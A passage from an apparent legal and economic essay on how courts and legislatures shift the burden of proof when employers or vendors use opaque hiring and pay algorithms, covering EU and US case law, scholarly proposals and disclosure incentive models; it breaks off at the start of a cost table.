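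The Court said that to rebut the presumption, Danfoss would have to show how it had applied its criteria. An employer in that position would "thus be forced to make his system of pay transparent". Danfoss did not need to give a special justification for rewarding seniority, but it had to show that flexibility about hours and places of work mattered for the workers' specific tasks. If "flexibility" meant the quality of someone's work, and men consistently got more for it, the Court concluded that the employer must have misapplied the criterion, since nobody could assume that women generally work less well.

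*Danfoss* is about as close as the Court has come to making an employer explain a system or lose the case. An employer that calculates bonuses with a points table could quickly explain how it applied each criterion, but one that uses a neural network has no separate criteria to explain. It could offer a statistical analysis showing that the pay gap disappears among people with the same training, experience and hours, and a judge might accept that. But the analysis would not show how the system sets bonuses, so it may not satisfy the wording of *Danfoss*. The Court does not appear to have considered this question for a machine-learning model.

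It is also uncertain whether *Danfoss* applies to hiring. Lousada Arochena argues that it covers recruitment, promotion and redundancy, and every protected characteristic. This is sensible, because secrecy hampers a rejected applicant at least as much as an underpaid employee. But he also notes that earlier proposals for the EU's 1997 directive on proof would have expressly shifted the burden whenever a respondent used a system or took a decision that lacked transparency, and would have given claimants a right to see documents. The member states' governments adopted neither provision.

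### When the defendant won't say

Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for the same software job at a German company, Speech Design. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired anyone else. She sued for sex, age and ethnic discrimination, and asked for the successful candidate's file.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2012 that Galina Meister had no right to the employer's file, but that a refusal to give any information could be one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. The court's press release on the judgment, *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), mentions two other facts that the German judges could consider: the company did not dispute that her expertise matched the advertisement, and it did not invite her to an interview after either notice.

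The advocate general advising the Court had warned that an employer who keeps all the evidence to himself can make his decisions "virtually unchallengeable". The Court's ruling only partly removes that danger. When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim.

An employer's refusal to disclose information is often weak evidence of discrimination, which may be why the Court was so cautious. Suppose 20% of employers sued by rejected applicants have discriminated. Half of those refuse to disclose anything, and so do 40% of the innocent ones, out of habit or concern for other candidates' privacy. Among every 100 employers sued, 10 guilty and 32 innocent ones refuse, so a refusal raises the probability of discrimination only from 20% to about 24%. A rule that shifted the burden of proof because of a refusal alone would in effect penalize secrecy.

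A company can avoid even this mild inference fairly easily. In *Kelly* (2011), a man rejected for a course at University College Dublin wanted the other candidates' application files and scoring sheets, and the university offered redacted copies. Ringelheim reads the two cases together to mean that privacy law may justify partial disclosure, while a total refusal can count against the respondent. A vendor could probably protect its customers by supplying a short technical summary with the sensitive parts redacted.

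Sometimes a claimant cannot get figures even though nobody is hiding them. Minoo Schuch-Ghannadan, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, challenged an Austrian law on fixed-term university contracts that treated part-time and full-time staff differently. She had no data on the university workers it covered, so in 2019 the EU Court of Justice let her use statistics on part-time work across the Austrian labour market. The judges in *Dothard* and the SafeRent case accepted general figures for similar reasons. Accepting such figures doesn't punish the respondent for the missing data, but it gives a company with better data on its own applicants a good reason to produce them.

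### Duties to publish and duties to check

A legislature can avoid arguments about how suspicious a defendant's silence is by imposing a duty of disclosure and shifting the burden of proof to defendants who breach it. The EU did this in its 2023 Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 7, 2026. Employers must make their criteria for setting pay easily accessible and, on request, tell workers the average pay of men and women doing comparable work. Larger employers must also report their gender pay gaps.

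Under Article 18, an employer that has not carried out these duties must prove in any pay discrimination dispute that it did not discriminate. The worker does not first have to show a pay gap, as the women at Danfoss did. The employer can avoid this burden by proving that its breach was "manifestly unintentional and of a minor character".

The directive puts pressure on employers to know both their pay outcomes and the criteria behind them. An employer that uses a neural network to set bonuses can calculate averages for men and women without understanding the network, but it will have trouble stating the criteria. It could publish a list of inputs and hope that a court accepts the list as criteria, but a written formula would be safer. The directive covers only pay, however, so it does not help applicants rejected by a hiring model.

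The Court of Justice has also held a missing assessment against an employer. In *Otero Ramos* (2017), a Spanish nurse who was breastfeeding said that her job in an emergency department put her and her baby at risk, but the hospital certified that the job was safe. EU law requires employers to assess such risks for the individual woman. *Proving discrimination* (Mealha, 2026), a set of slides by a legal adviser at the EU's General Court, lists an assessment that did not examine the woman's own situation among the facts that can raise a presumption of sex discrimination. The employer then has to prove that it made a proper assessment. Under the judgment, as quoted in training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law, a certificate of fitness without supporting explanations cannot settle the matter. By the same reasoning, a vendor's unexplained certificate that its model is "bias-tested"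 should not settle the matter either.

Public authorities in Britain have a broader duty to consider equality when they adopt a policy. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in public places. Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, notes that nobody gave the Court of Appeal concrete evidence that the software discriminated. The court still ruled in 2020 that the police had breached this duty, because they had never tried to find out whether the software discriminated. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret, but the judges said that commercial confidentiality, though understandable, did not excuse a public authority from the duty.

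The police could have met that duty by testing the software's error rates for different groups, without anyone having to explain the network. A private warehouse has no equivalent duty, so a claimant could not use the ruling directly against Harbour or Northside.

### Asking for an explanation before suing

European claimants can also use data-protection law to collect evidence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the credit-scoring firm must intelligibly explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, and that supplying a complex formula would not be enough.

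If the firm claims trade secrecy, it has to show the disputed material to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much of it the customer can see. This improves on *Meister*, where the company could refuse disclosure and risk a court counting the refusal against it.

It may not give developers much more reason to build interpretable models, though. The Court suggested that a firm could meet the duty by telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A post-hoc explanation can do that, so Harbour could probably comply without anyone understanding its network.

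The right also covers only the applicant's own data. She may learn that a career break lowered her score, which is a useful lead, but she still needs group figures to find out how many other women lost points for the same reason.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. Grozdanovski argues that this right may be easier to use than the GDPR's, both in what a person can learn and in the conditions for asking. He separates three things a rejected applicant might want to know: the logic behind the model's output, the reasons a human relied on it, and whether the system complies with the AI Act. Neither law makes disclosure automatic, and the right under Article 86 depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems taking effect.

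The AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of the duty of care if it refused. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between somebody's fault and the system's output. For systems outside the high-risk category, that presumption would have applied only if the judge found the link excessively difficult to prove, so an opaque system would have been more likely to trigger it. The claimant would usually still have had to prove the fault.

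The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 contains some similar presumptions, but under its recitals discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

### Two European decisions on algorithms

#### Deliveroo's rider ranking

Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their shifts through an app. Those with the best statistics could start booking at 11 a.m. on Mondays, and the others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when fewer good shifts remained. The statistics measured how reliably riders turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked the busiest weekend evenings. A rider's statistics worsened if he missed a shift without cancelling in time, whether he had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike.

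Three trade unions sued Deliveroo, and a court in Bologna ruled for them on December 31, 2020. It held that the ranking indirectly discriminated against riders who joined strikes, because Italian law protects trade-union belief. The unions did not need figures showing that strikers had lost shifts, because the disadvantage followed from how the ranking treated absences. Deliveroo had not shown how the algorithm calculated riders' statistics, which the judge said prevented a closer examination. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling.

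Deliveroo could have relied on evidence about outcomes and tried to prove from its booking records that riders kept their places after a strike. Or it could have produced the calculation and shown that strikes were excluded from it. If it could do neither, it had to justify the rule. That would have been difficult because the system already made exceptions for some injuries and technical faults, so Deliveroo could evidently consider why a rider was absent.

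Deliveroo's ranking rested on two simple measures, and one of its engineers could presumably have explained it to the judge. The company's problem was that it kept quiet about a rule that looked bad, though commentators often treat the case as a judgment against a black box. A full explanation might have made Deliveroo lose sooner.

#### The exam software that couldn't see a student

Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, had to take exams at home during the pandemic while monitored by Proctorio, which uses face detection. The software kept reporting "room too dark" or "face not found", but it worked when she shone a lamp directly on her face, according to DutchNews' *Software algorithm may have discriminated student* (2022). She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives non-binding opinions on discrimination.

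In December 2022 the Institute found that she had raised a presumption of discrimination, based on two facts she could establish without examining the software. Nobody disputed that she had had trouble logging in, and research showed that facial recognition generally works less well on darker skin. The university answered that other students had also had problems and that none had complained about skin colour. Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* reports that the university also blamed an unstable internet connection.

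The Institute wanted evidence it could check, and Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* describes two gaps in what the university provided. The university had supplied no figures on other students' average login times, and an outside study that was supposed to clear Proctorio was not available to the public or the Institute. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to rebut the presumption of discrimination. Its chair called the interim opinion a milestone because no earlier claim of algorithmic discrimination had got this far.

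The university responded with data, and in October 2023 the Institute found that the university had not discriminated by using the software. The data showed that Pocornie had not had more trouble than other students, as Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) reports. However, the Institute found that the university had discriminated in handling her complaint.

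No one had to explain how the face detector worked at any stage. The presumption worked in that it made the university produce new information, which helped its case. A rule that ended the case in 2022 because the system was opaque might have reached the wrong result.

However, the data addressed only one student's case. VU Amsterdam's statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), says that no discrimination occurred "in this individual case". Suppose a detector fails in 10% of exams taken by dark-skinned students and in 4% of those taken by others. If failures are independent, a dark-skinned student who sits five exams has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of never having a problem. Her records would then defeat her complaint, even though the software fails dark-skinned students two and a half times as often as others. To rule out such a disparity, the university would have needed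 the detector's results by skin colour, which European universities seldom record.

*Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), from the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, presents the ruling as an example of how hard it is to prove algorithmic discrimination. That seems right about the software's effect on dark-skinned students generally, which nobody established either way. But the evidence about Pocornie's own experience was much better at the end of the case than at the beginning.

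### Missing and destroyed records in the United States

Under the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, employers are supposed to keep data on how their selection procedures affect groups defined by race, sex and ethnicity. If an employer hasn't kept this data and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labour market, federal enforcement agencies may infer that the selection process has an adverse impact (section 4(D), 29 C.F.R. § 1607.4(D)).

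Suppose women are 40% of the people near Northside who could do a supervisor's job, but only 16% of its supervisors. The EEOC could infer that Northside's hiring process harms women, even though nobody has the selection rates. To rebut the inference, Northside would have to reconstruct the missing figures, perhaps from applicants' first names, or show that something else explains the makeup of its workforce. Its clear points table would not be enough. Harbour understands its model far less well, but faces no such inference because it has kept its figures.

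The inference establishes only adverse impact, so an employer that can validate its points table still has a defence. Under the Guidelines, agencies "may" draw the inference, but judges are not told to draw it for private plaintiffs. The Guidelines do not cover age, so they do not apply to the ages reportedly missing from the Workday data. The agency best placed to use the rule has dropped its disparate-impact cases and plans to repeal the record-keeping duties the rule depends on.

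Judges have more power when the evidence once existed. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information. If it doesn't, and information is lost that the other side can't get elsewhere, the judge may order whatever is needed to cure the harm. But the judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of it.

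If a vendor retrains its model every month, whether Rule 37(e) applies depends on when Harbour overwrites the version that scored an applicant. The rule doesn't apply if Harbour overwrites it before having any reason to expect a dispute. If Harbour keeps overwriting versions after the applicant complains, a judge could let her tell the jury about it, and could impose a harsher sanction if Harbour meant to destroy the evidence. A separate EEOC regulation requires employers to keep application records for a year and, once someone files a charge, until the case ends. It isn't clear whether a model's weights count as such a record.

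These rules don't cover information that nobody created. They penalize secrecy only when a party disobeys a judge's order to disclose, in which case the judge may treat the disputed facts as proved. Workday didn't face that risk over its bias-testing data because the magistrate judge refused to order disclosure.

| Rule | Trigger | What else the claimant or agency needs | What rebuts it |
|---|---|---|---|
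| *Danfoss* | Nobody can follow the pay system | Lower average pay for women across a large group | Showing how the employer applied its criteria |
| *Meister* | Refusal of all information | Other suspicious facts | An objective reason, or evidence against those facts |
| *Schuch-Ghannadan* | Claimant can't get specific data | General statistics showing a disparity | Better data, or a justification |
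| Pay Transparency Directive | Breach of a duty to disclose or report on pay | A pay discrimination claim | Proof of no discrimination, or of a minor and unintentional breach |
| Section 4(D) | No data on group outcomes | Underrepresentation in the job | Reconstructed figures, or another explanation |
| Rule 37(e) presumption | Loss of electronic records | Intent to deprive the opponent | Evidence of an innocent loss |

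A company has to explain how the system works only under *Danfoss* and, in part, the Pay Transparency Directive. It can usually answer the other rules with numbers, records or an innocent explanation for their absence.

### Proposals for a stronger presumption

Several scholars want courts to go further. In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, Ajunwa (2020) proposes a new claim under Title VII, "discrimination per se", for workers who can prove neither intent nor a statistical disparity. A worker would argue that a hiring practice is so egregious that the employer should have to prove it non-discriminatory. One example is using proxy variables that harm or could harm a protected group.

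Her proposal is modeled on negligence per se, under which a person who breaks a safety law is automatically treated as careless. In *Osborne v. McMasters* (1889), a drugstore clerk in Minnesota sold a customer poison without the label that state law required. The customer drank it and died, and the missing label was enough to establish negligence. Under her proposal, if an employer failed to audit its hiring software for disparate impact and correct any it found, a court would treat that failure as prima facie evidence of discriminatory intent.

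Minnesota had a law about labels, but Title VII does not expressly require audits, so courts applying the proposal would have no clear breach to point to until a legislature created the duty. Although Ajunwa pairs her doctrine with such a duty, she deliberately leaves the meaning of "egregious" to later cases. A developer reading her article therefore could not tell which models would trigger the presumption. An employer could avoid the clearest trigger by auditing an opaque model and fixing any problems it found.

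The essay *Impact Ipsa Loquitur*, by two law professors at Fordham and Brooklyn, makes a related proposal for consumer lending. Once a claimant raised an inference of either racial disparity or predatory lending, the lender would have to show both that its algorithm is racially neutral and that the resulting loans are fair. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets an accident victim rely on the accident as evidence of carelessness, as in the classic example of a barrel falling out of a warehouse window.

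Ordinary disparate-impact law lacks the second requirement. In a lawsuit against the car-finance company Credit Acceptance, federal and New York officials alleged that its algorithm predicted how much money the company would collect from a borrower, including through repossession, rather than whether the borrower could afford the loan. If such a model predicted very well, a lender might call it a business necessity, but the lender would have a hard time showing that the loans were fair.

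A lender could offer that proof with figures on prices, defaults and repossessions, without showing how its model works. The essay's proposal depended on the CFPB and other regulators treating discriminatory effects as unfair practices. Both the CFPB and the FTC have since abandoned disparate impact, which leaves mainly state attorneys general to try the idea.

#### Negligence with the burden reversed

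Under ordinary negligence law, opacity can protect a defendant, because a careless person is liable only for harm he could have foreseen. Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, quotes Andrew Selbst's view that without explainable AI it is "essentially impossible" to say that somebody should have foreseen an AI's error.

Páez answers that there is now so much evidence of biased hiring tools that employers should always foresee bias. Under his approach, the claimant would need to show only that the employer took no precautions, and the employer would have to prove that it tried to avoid bias. He compares this with drug development, where companies must test a new molecule for harm because nobody can deduce its effects from its structure. Employers would rely on reports covering a model's purpose, data, measured performance and intended uses, and the failings of earlier versions.

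The comparison with drugs is a good one, because people can test things they don't understand. Páez's factual premise, that most algorithmic hiring practices are discriminatory, is less well supported. His evidence is a handful of studies of particular advertising systems and CV search engines, plus Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. One of those studies found only a small gender gap between similar candidates.

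His rule also differs from the European ones in how an employer can rebut it. If the employer has taken suitable precautions, the harm counts as unforeseeable, so an employer that had tested its model and tried to prevent harm could win even if the model still rejected far more women than men. Some American states already attach presumptions to paperwork in a similar way.

#### A duty to explain

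James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich made the proposal that deals most directly with incomprehensible models in 2017, in a mock judgment for the supreme court of a fictional state called Zootopia. Under the judgment, once a worker has proved a disparate impact, the employer loses unless it can show both that its model's scores correlate with good performance and why they do.

Of all these proposals, this one gives a developer the clearest reason to build an interpretable model, because a validation study on its own would no longer be enough. It also avoids the main weakness of a presumption based on opacity alone. If careful and careless employers buy the same kinds of neural network, a judge can't tell from a network's opacity whether it discriminates. In Zootopia, the worker has already proved the disparity. The employer loses for failing to justify that known harm, so nobody has to infer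 harm from the model's complexity.

The rule burdens employers whose models work for reasons nobody has discovered yet. A supermarket acting in good faith would have to give up a well-validated network even if no less discriminatory alternative existed. Whether that is fair depends on how much one trusts a correlation, and American courts have so far trusted correlations more than Zootopia's court does.

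### The objection that nobody can carry the burden

Grozdanovski doubts that moving the burden of proof solves the problem. A person usually knows when someone has harmed her, but an applicant may have no idea that a model discriminated against her. His example is a university admissions model that appears to judge grades but also uses applicants' addresses and rejects people from racially mixed areas. The claimant can't establish the facts that would raise a presumption of discrimination. Even if she does, the respondent may be no better able to see inside the model. Grozdanovski considers proving algorithmic discrimination a colossal and unrealistic task for both sides because it would require overcoming this opacity.

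This argument is persuasive for *Danfoss*, where the employer had to show how it applied its criteria, but less so for most other cases. Pocornie raised a presumption of discrimination with evidence of a login problem and published research, and the university rebutted it with data, although the face detector remained opaque. Proof becomes unrealistic mainly when the law requires a party to show why a model decided as it did. In a dispute about the model's effects on people, the parties need records.

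One of the two remedies he has suggested is a right for victims to obtain evidence. Courts would derive it by reading discrimination law together with the GDPR. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, part of that right exists, but it doesn't cover other applicants' results.

The other is a new defence that would let a respondent rebut the presumption by proving that the algorithm had developed the bias autonomously. This would help a small employer that bought a product in good faith and could not have known what it had learned. But the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that liability for discrimination does not depend on fault. Nearly every bias that a model picks up from its training data could also be called autonomous, so the defence could let a vendor reduce its customers' legal risk by supervising its models less closely.

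## Whether penalising opacity leads developers to explainable models

If a company loses lawsuits because it can't explain its model, it seems likely to ask for one it can explain. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) predicted that the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since abandoned, would lead companies to invest heavily in explainable models, "even if such models do not actually improve accuracy or safety". The paper advised deployers of high-risk systems to avoid black-box models.

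The reasoning has four premises:

1. The company can produce evidence about its model more cheaply than the person suing it.
2. A presumption against the company makes an opaque model expensive to keep.
3. Whoever bears that expense chooses the model.
4. An interpretable model is the cheapest way to avoid the expense.

If all four are true, presumptions against opacity will produce interpretable models. If any of them fails, companies may respond in some other way.

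### Who can produce the evidence most cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of production as a way to save money. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and the side with the burden presents it only if it helps. The other side presents nothing. A claimant with the burden therefore spends money only when the company has broken the law, while a company with the burden spends money only when it hasn't. Litigation is cheaper with the burden on the claimant if

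P(violation) × claimant's cost < P(no violation) × company's cost

The probabilities depend on what the court already knows about the case. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, 90% of people obey the law, and evidence costs the claimant 50% more than it costs the defendant. The claimant should then bear the burden of proof unless the facts already before the court are more than six times as likely if the defendant broke the law as if it didn't.

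With an opaque model, the costs can be far more unequal. Suppose the supermarket chain could produce its selection rates for $20,000, while a rejected applicant would spend $400,000 on lawyers and experts to get them. If 90% of companies obey the law, the two sides of the inequality are $40,000 and $18,000, so the chain should produce the figures even if the court has seen nothing suspicious. The applicant's right to demand documents doesn't remove this difference, because Hay and Spier count the cost of searching the other side's files, many of which will contain nothing useful.

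They give Title VII as an example of a sensible shift in the burden, because an employer can show why it dismissed a group of women more easily than the women can. But this assumes that somebody at the company knows the reason. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues that even an expert with the defendant's full cooperation, including its documentation, training data and logs, would have difficulty proving fault, because some AI systems are opaque and unpredictable and don't rely on causal relationships. The company's own expert would have much the same difficulty, since they would be working from the same files.

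Statistics can often replace an explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) notes that AI systems are well suited to statistical evidence because they use data in highly reproducible ways. It recommends such evidence where people can fully define the outcome they care about, or can accept waiting until some harm has happened and then measuring it. Disparate-impact cases mostly meet these conditions. The argument from cost is therefore strong when a court wants selection rates, but much weaker when it wants to know why the model produced them.

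### Whether a presumption makes opacity expensive

A presumption makes a company without evidence more likely to lose. But a company has a reason to improve its model only if a better model would help it in court, and economists disagree about whether shifting the burden of proof increases how much it helps.

In Hay and Spier's model, moving the burden of proof doesn't change how careful companies are if the law demands a sensible level of care. Evidence in the model is accurate and cheap, so courts always find careless companies liable and careful ones not liable. Hay and Spier don't say how often real disputes meet these conditions.

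Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the *other* party has the burden of proof. This conclusion is more awkward for supporters of presumptions. Existing law usually puts the burden on the other party. For example, an injured person must prove the defendant's negligence, but the defendant must prove that the injured person was careless too.

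For example, suppose losing a lawsuit costs an employer $1 million, and a careful employer must spend $200,000 to prove it was careful. If the employer has the burden of proof, a careful employer pays $200,000 and a careless one pays $1 million, so being careful saves $800,000. If the worker has the burden and can always prove carelessness, a careful employer pays nothing and a careless one still pays $1 million, so being careful saves the full $1 million.

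The result changes if the worker usually can't prove her case. If she can expose a careless employer only 10% of the time, being careful saves the employer $100,000 when she has the burden of proof and $800,000 when the employer has it. In this example, putting the burden on the employer gives it a stronger incentive to be careful whenever her chance of success is below 80%. A worker who knows only her own score probably has a much lower chance than that, so Sanchirico's finding seems a poor guide to opaque models.

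However, the presumption must also be easier for a careful company to rebut than for a careless one. Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000), in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, find that strong presumptions for defendants prevent lawsuits but encourage shirking, while strong presumptions for plaintiffs do the reverse. The best rule depends partly on how much better diligent defendants can defend themselves than shirkers can. If a vendor's certificate is enough to rebut a presumption, a careless employer can buy one as easily as a careful employer can, so the presumption encourages employers to buy certificates.

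### When silence is bad news

A court might not need a formal presumption if companies with good results disclosed them voluntarily and everyone distrusted the companies that didn't. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 how this could happen, as Dranove and Jin (2010) explain in their review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

Suppose four vendors know their models' selection-rate ratios, which are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Buyers know the four ratios but not which vendor has which. If all four vendors stay silent, buyers assume each model has the average ratio, 0.80. The vendor with 0.95 can do better by publishing its figure. The average of the remaining three is 0.75, so the vendor with 0.85 publishes too. That leaves an average of 0.70, so the vendor with 0.75 also publishes. Buyers then correctly conclude that the last silent vendor has the lowest ratio.

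This process, called unravelling, works only if the vendors know their own results, can publish them at no cost, and face buyers who draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) showed that it stops before every firm discloses if a silent firm may not know its own results.

Suppose there are 80 vendors, with 20 at each ratio, and half of the vendors at each ratio have never tested their models. The tested vendors with ratios of 0.95 and 0.85 publish. The silent group then contains 40 untested vendors, with an average ratio of 0.80, and 20 tested ones, with an average of 0.70. The group's average is about 0.77, so a vendor that knows its ratio is 0.75 or 0.65 does better by staying silent. A judge who assumed that every silent vendor had a ratio of 0.65 would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

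An adverse inference therefore works best against a company that certainly has the figures. People may not draw such inferences without being told to. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which players with favourable information disclosed it and players with unfavourable information kept quiet. Many of the players receiving the information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Jurors usually decide one case and never find out whether they were right, so a judge's instruction about missing evidence may be useful.

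### How compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

Requiring companies to disclose their test results, the obvious remedy for silence, can lead them to run fewer tests. In Matthews and Postlewaite's (1985) model, from *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, sellers test and disclose whenever disclosure is voluntary, but may not do so when it is mandatory.

When disclosure is voluntary, buyers can't distinguish a seller that has no results from one that is hiding bad results. A seller gains little from not testing because buyers will suspect bad results anyway. When disclosure is compulsory and sellers obey the rule, silence shows that the seller never ran the test. Buyers then assume its product is average, and the seller avoids the risk of a bad result by not testing.

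Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find the same effect across firms with different costs of learning about their products. Some firms still test when disclosure is compulsory, but fewer than when it is voluntary.

Suppose a bias test has a 60% chance of a good result, which would save the supermarket's vendor $1 million in disputes. It also has a 40% chance of a bad result, which would cost the vendor $1.5 million if an opponent saw it. If the vendor may keep a bad result secret at no cost, the test is worth 0.6 × $1 million = $600,000. If it must disclose every result, the test is worth $600,000 − (0.4 × $1.5 million) = $0, and the vendor won't pay for it unless it plans to use a bad result to fix the model.

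Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better for society, since compulsory disclosure has the advantage of making more of the existing information public. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, even favoured compulsory disclosure for sellers, because he found that they gather too much information when they may keep it secret. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. A vendor likewise knows more about its model than an applicant does. Shavell's reason for favouring compulsory disclosure may also not apply to hiring models, since few people complain that companies test them for bias too often.

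Polinsky and Shavell find that the disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Customers always receive compensation for harm, so they don't need to know the risk. This probably doesn't apply to rejected applicants, because they often don't know that a model screened them and few ever receive compensation.

A law can also punish companies for hiding results. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a rule under which an investigator sometimes catches a seller withholding information, and the seller then pays damages. A company that never ran a test has nothing to withhold, so this penalty doesn't affect it.

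The incentive changes if the law penalises the lack of a test. Suppose that without test results, the vendor faces a presumption that costs it $800,000 on average. Under compulsory disclosure, testing is still worth nothing in itself, but it now avoids that loss, so the vendor would pay up to $800,000 for a test. Section 4(D) of the Uniform Guidelines similarly lets agencies hold missing group data against an employer.

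The legislature then has to specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A vendor that had to test its selection rates by sex might likewise never test them by age.

### The vendor designs the model and the customer gets sued

Workers and tenants usually sue the company that rejected them, but a vendor often designed the model that company used. A company penalised for using an opaque model therefore has only partial control over how explainable the model is, because it can choose between vendors but can't redesign a vendor's model.

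Contracts determine how much of a customer's loss the vendor bears. Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to roughly the fees the customer has paid. If the supermarket pays $100,000 a year and the limit is one year's fees, the vendor bears at most 1% of a $10 million loss. An indemnity, a promise to cover the supermarket's losses, would give the vendor a strong reason to design a defensible model. But a vendor with thousands of customers might hesitate to give one, because a single flaw in the model could lead all of them to claim at once. Judge Lin's ruling that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent gives vendors a more direct reason to care whether their models are defensible.

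A duty that applies only to customers can even make vendors do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that creates a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue.

In a simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 units, so the product has 1.0 units of safety and each company makes 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

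Suppose a regulator requires the second company to bring safety up to 0.8 units. The first company can then add nothing, because the second must make up the difference. The first earns 0.8 and the second earns 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. The rule has lowered safety from 1.0 to 0.8. If the regulator instead requires the first company to reach 0.6 and the second to reach 1.2, each earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84. The product is safer and both companies earn more than they did without regulation.

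"Safety" here could stand for testing a model for bias. If a presumption applies only to employers, and a modest test is enough to rebut it, a vendor could stop testing and leave the work to its customers. It couldn't leave interpretability to them, because an employer can't turn a finished neural network into a points table. If courts accepted only a readable model, employers would have to refuse the network, and the vendor would lose sales until it offered a readable one. So a rule that applies only to employers can influence vendors' designs, but it works best when employers can't solve the problem themselves.

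Vendors may also want to provide explanations to shift liability onto their customers. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) compares a medical "Oracle" that gives answers without reasons to an "AI Colleague" that explains them, and discusses how the difference affects the division of liability between the manufacturer and the doctor or hospital. In hiring, a recruiter who receives reasons has something to check, and the vendor could argue that she should have noticed a bad one. A post-hoc explanation would be enough for that argument, so the vendor would not need to build an explainable model to make it.

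### Whether a readable model is the cheapest solution

A company under pressure to reduce a disparity may find it cheaper to test and correct an opaque model than to replace it. The most direct evidence comes from consumer credit. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) used credit bureau records on over 200,000 borrowers to train a scoring model with more than 500 inputs. The model combined many small decision trees, which made it hard to read as a whole. A lender using it without restrictions would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants.

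They compared two ways to regulate this lender. A regulator could restrict the lender to a simple formula with a few main inputs. Or the regulator could allow the complex model, but check a short summary of how a few inputs affect the scores and reject any model whose summary showed a problem.

The simple formula reduced the approval gap by only 1.0 point, to 3.5, and predicted repayment considerably worse. With the complex model and a general summary of its behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When the summary focused on the inputs most closely related to group differences, the gap fell almost to zero and predictions remained good. Both the lender and the regulator did better with this approach than with the simple formula.

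Blattner and colleagues conclude that a regulator should insist on a fully transparent model only if the lender's goals differ greatly from its own, or if a simple model loses little accuracy. But their simple formula is a fairly weak comparison, and a better interpretable model might have closed more of the gap. Their method also requires the regulator to know which inputs are related to group differences, so somebody must have data on group membership. Still, the study shows that a company can satisfy a regulator concerned about disparities while keeping a model that neither of them fully understands.

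*Accountability of AI Under the Law* warns that designing a system to explain itself takes considerable engineering work, which could put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

### An invented example

Suppose a hotel group builds its own hiring model and would lose $10 million if a court found it liable. It has four choices. It can use an opaque model and measure nothing, or leave that model unchanged and add policies and certificates. It can test the opaque model's effects on different groups and correct the problems it finds. Or it can build an interpretable model.

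All the numbers are invented. The total cost of each choice is

up-front cost + chance of a challenge × chance of losing × $10 million

With a 5% chance of a challenge and no presumption, a group that measures nothing has a 30% chance of losing if it is challenged. Its expected cost is 0.05 × 0.30 × $10 million = $150,000. The table shows total costs in thousands of dollars, with the chance of losing in brackets.

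| Choice | Up-front cost | No presumption, 5% challenged | Documents rebut the presumption, 5% challenged | Only test results or a readable model rebut it, 5% challenged | Only test results or a readable model rebut it, 20% challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
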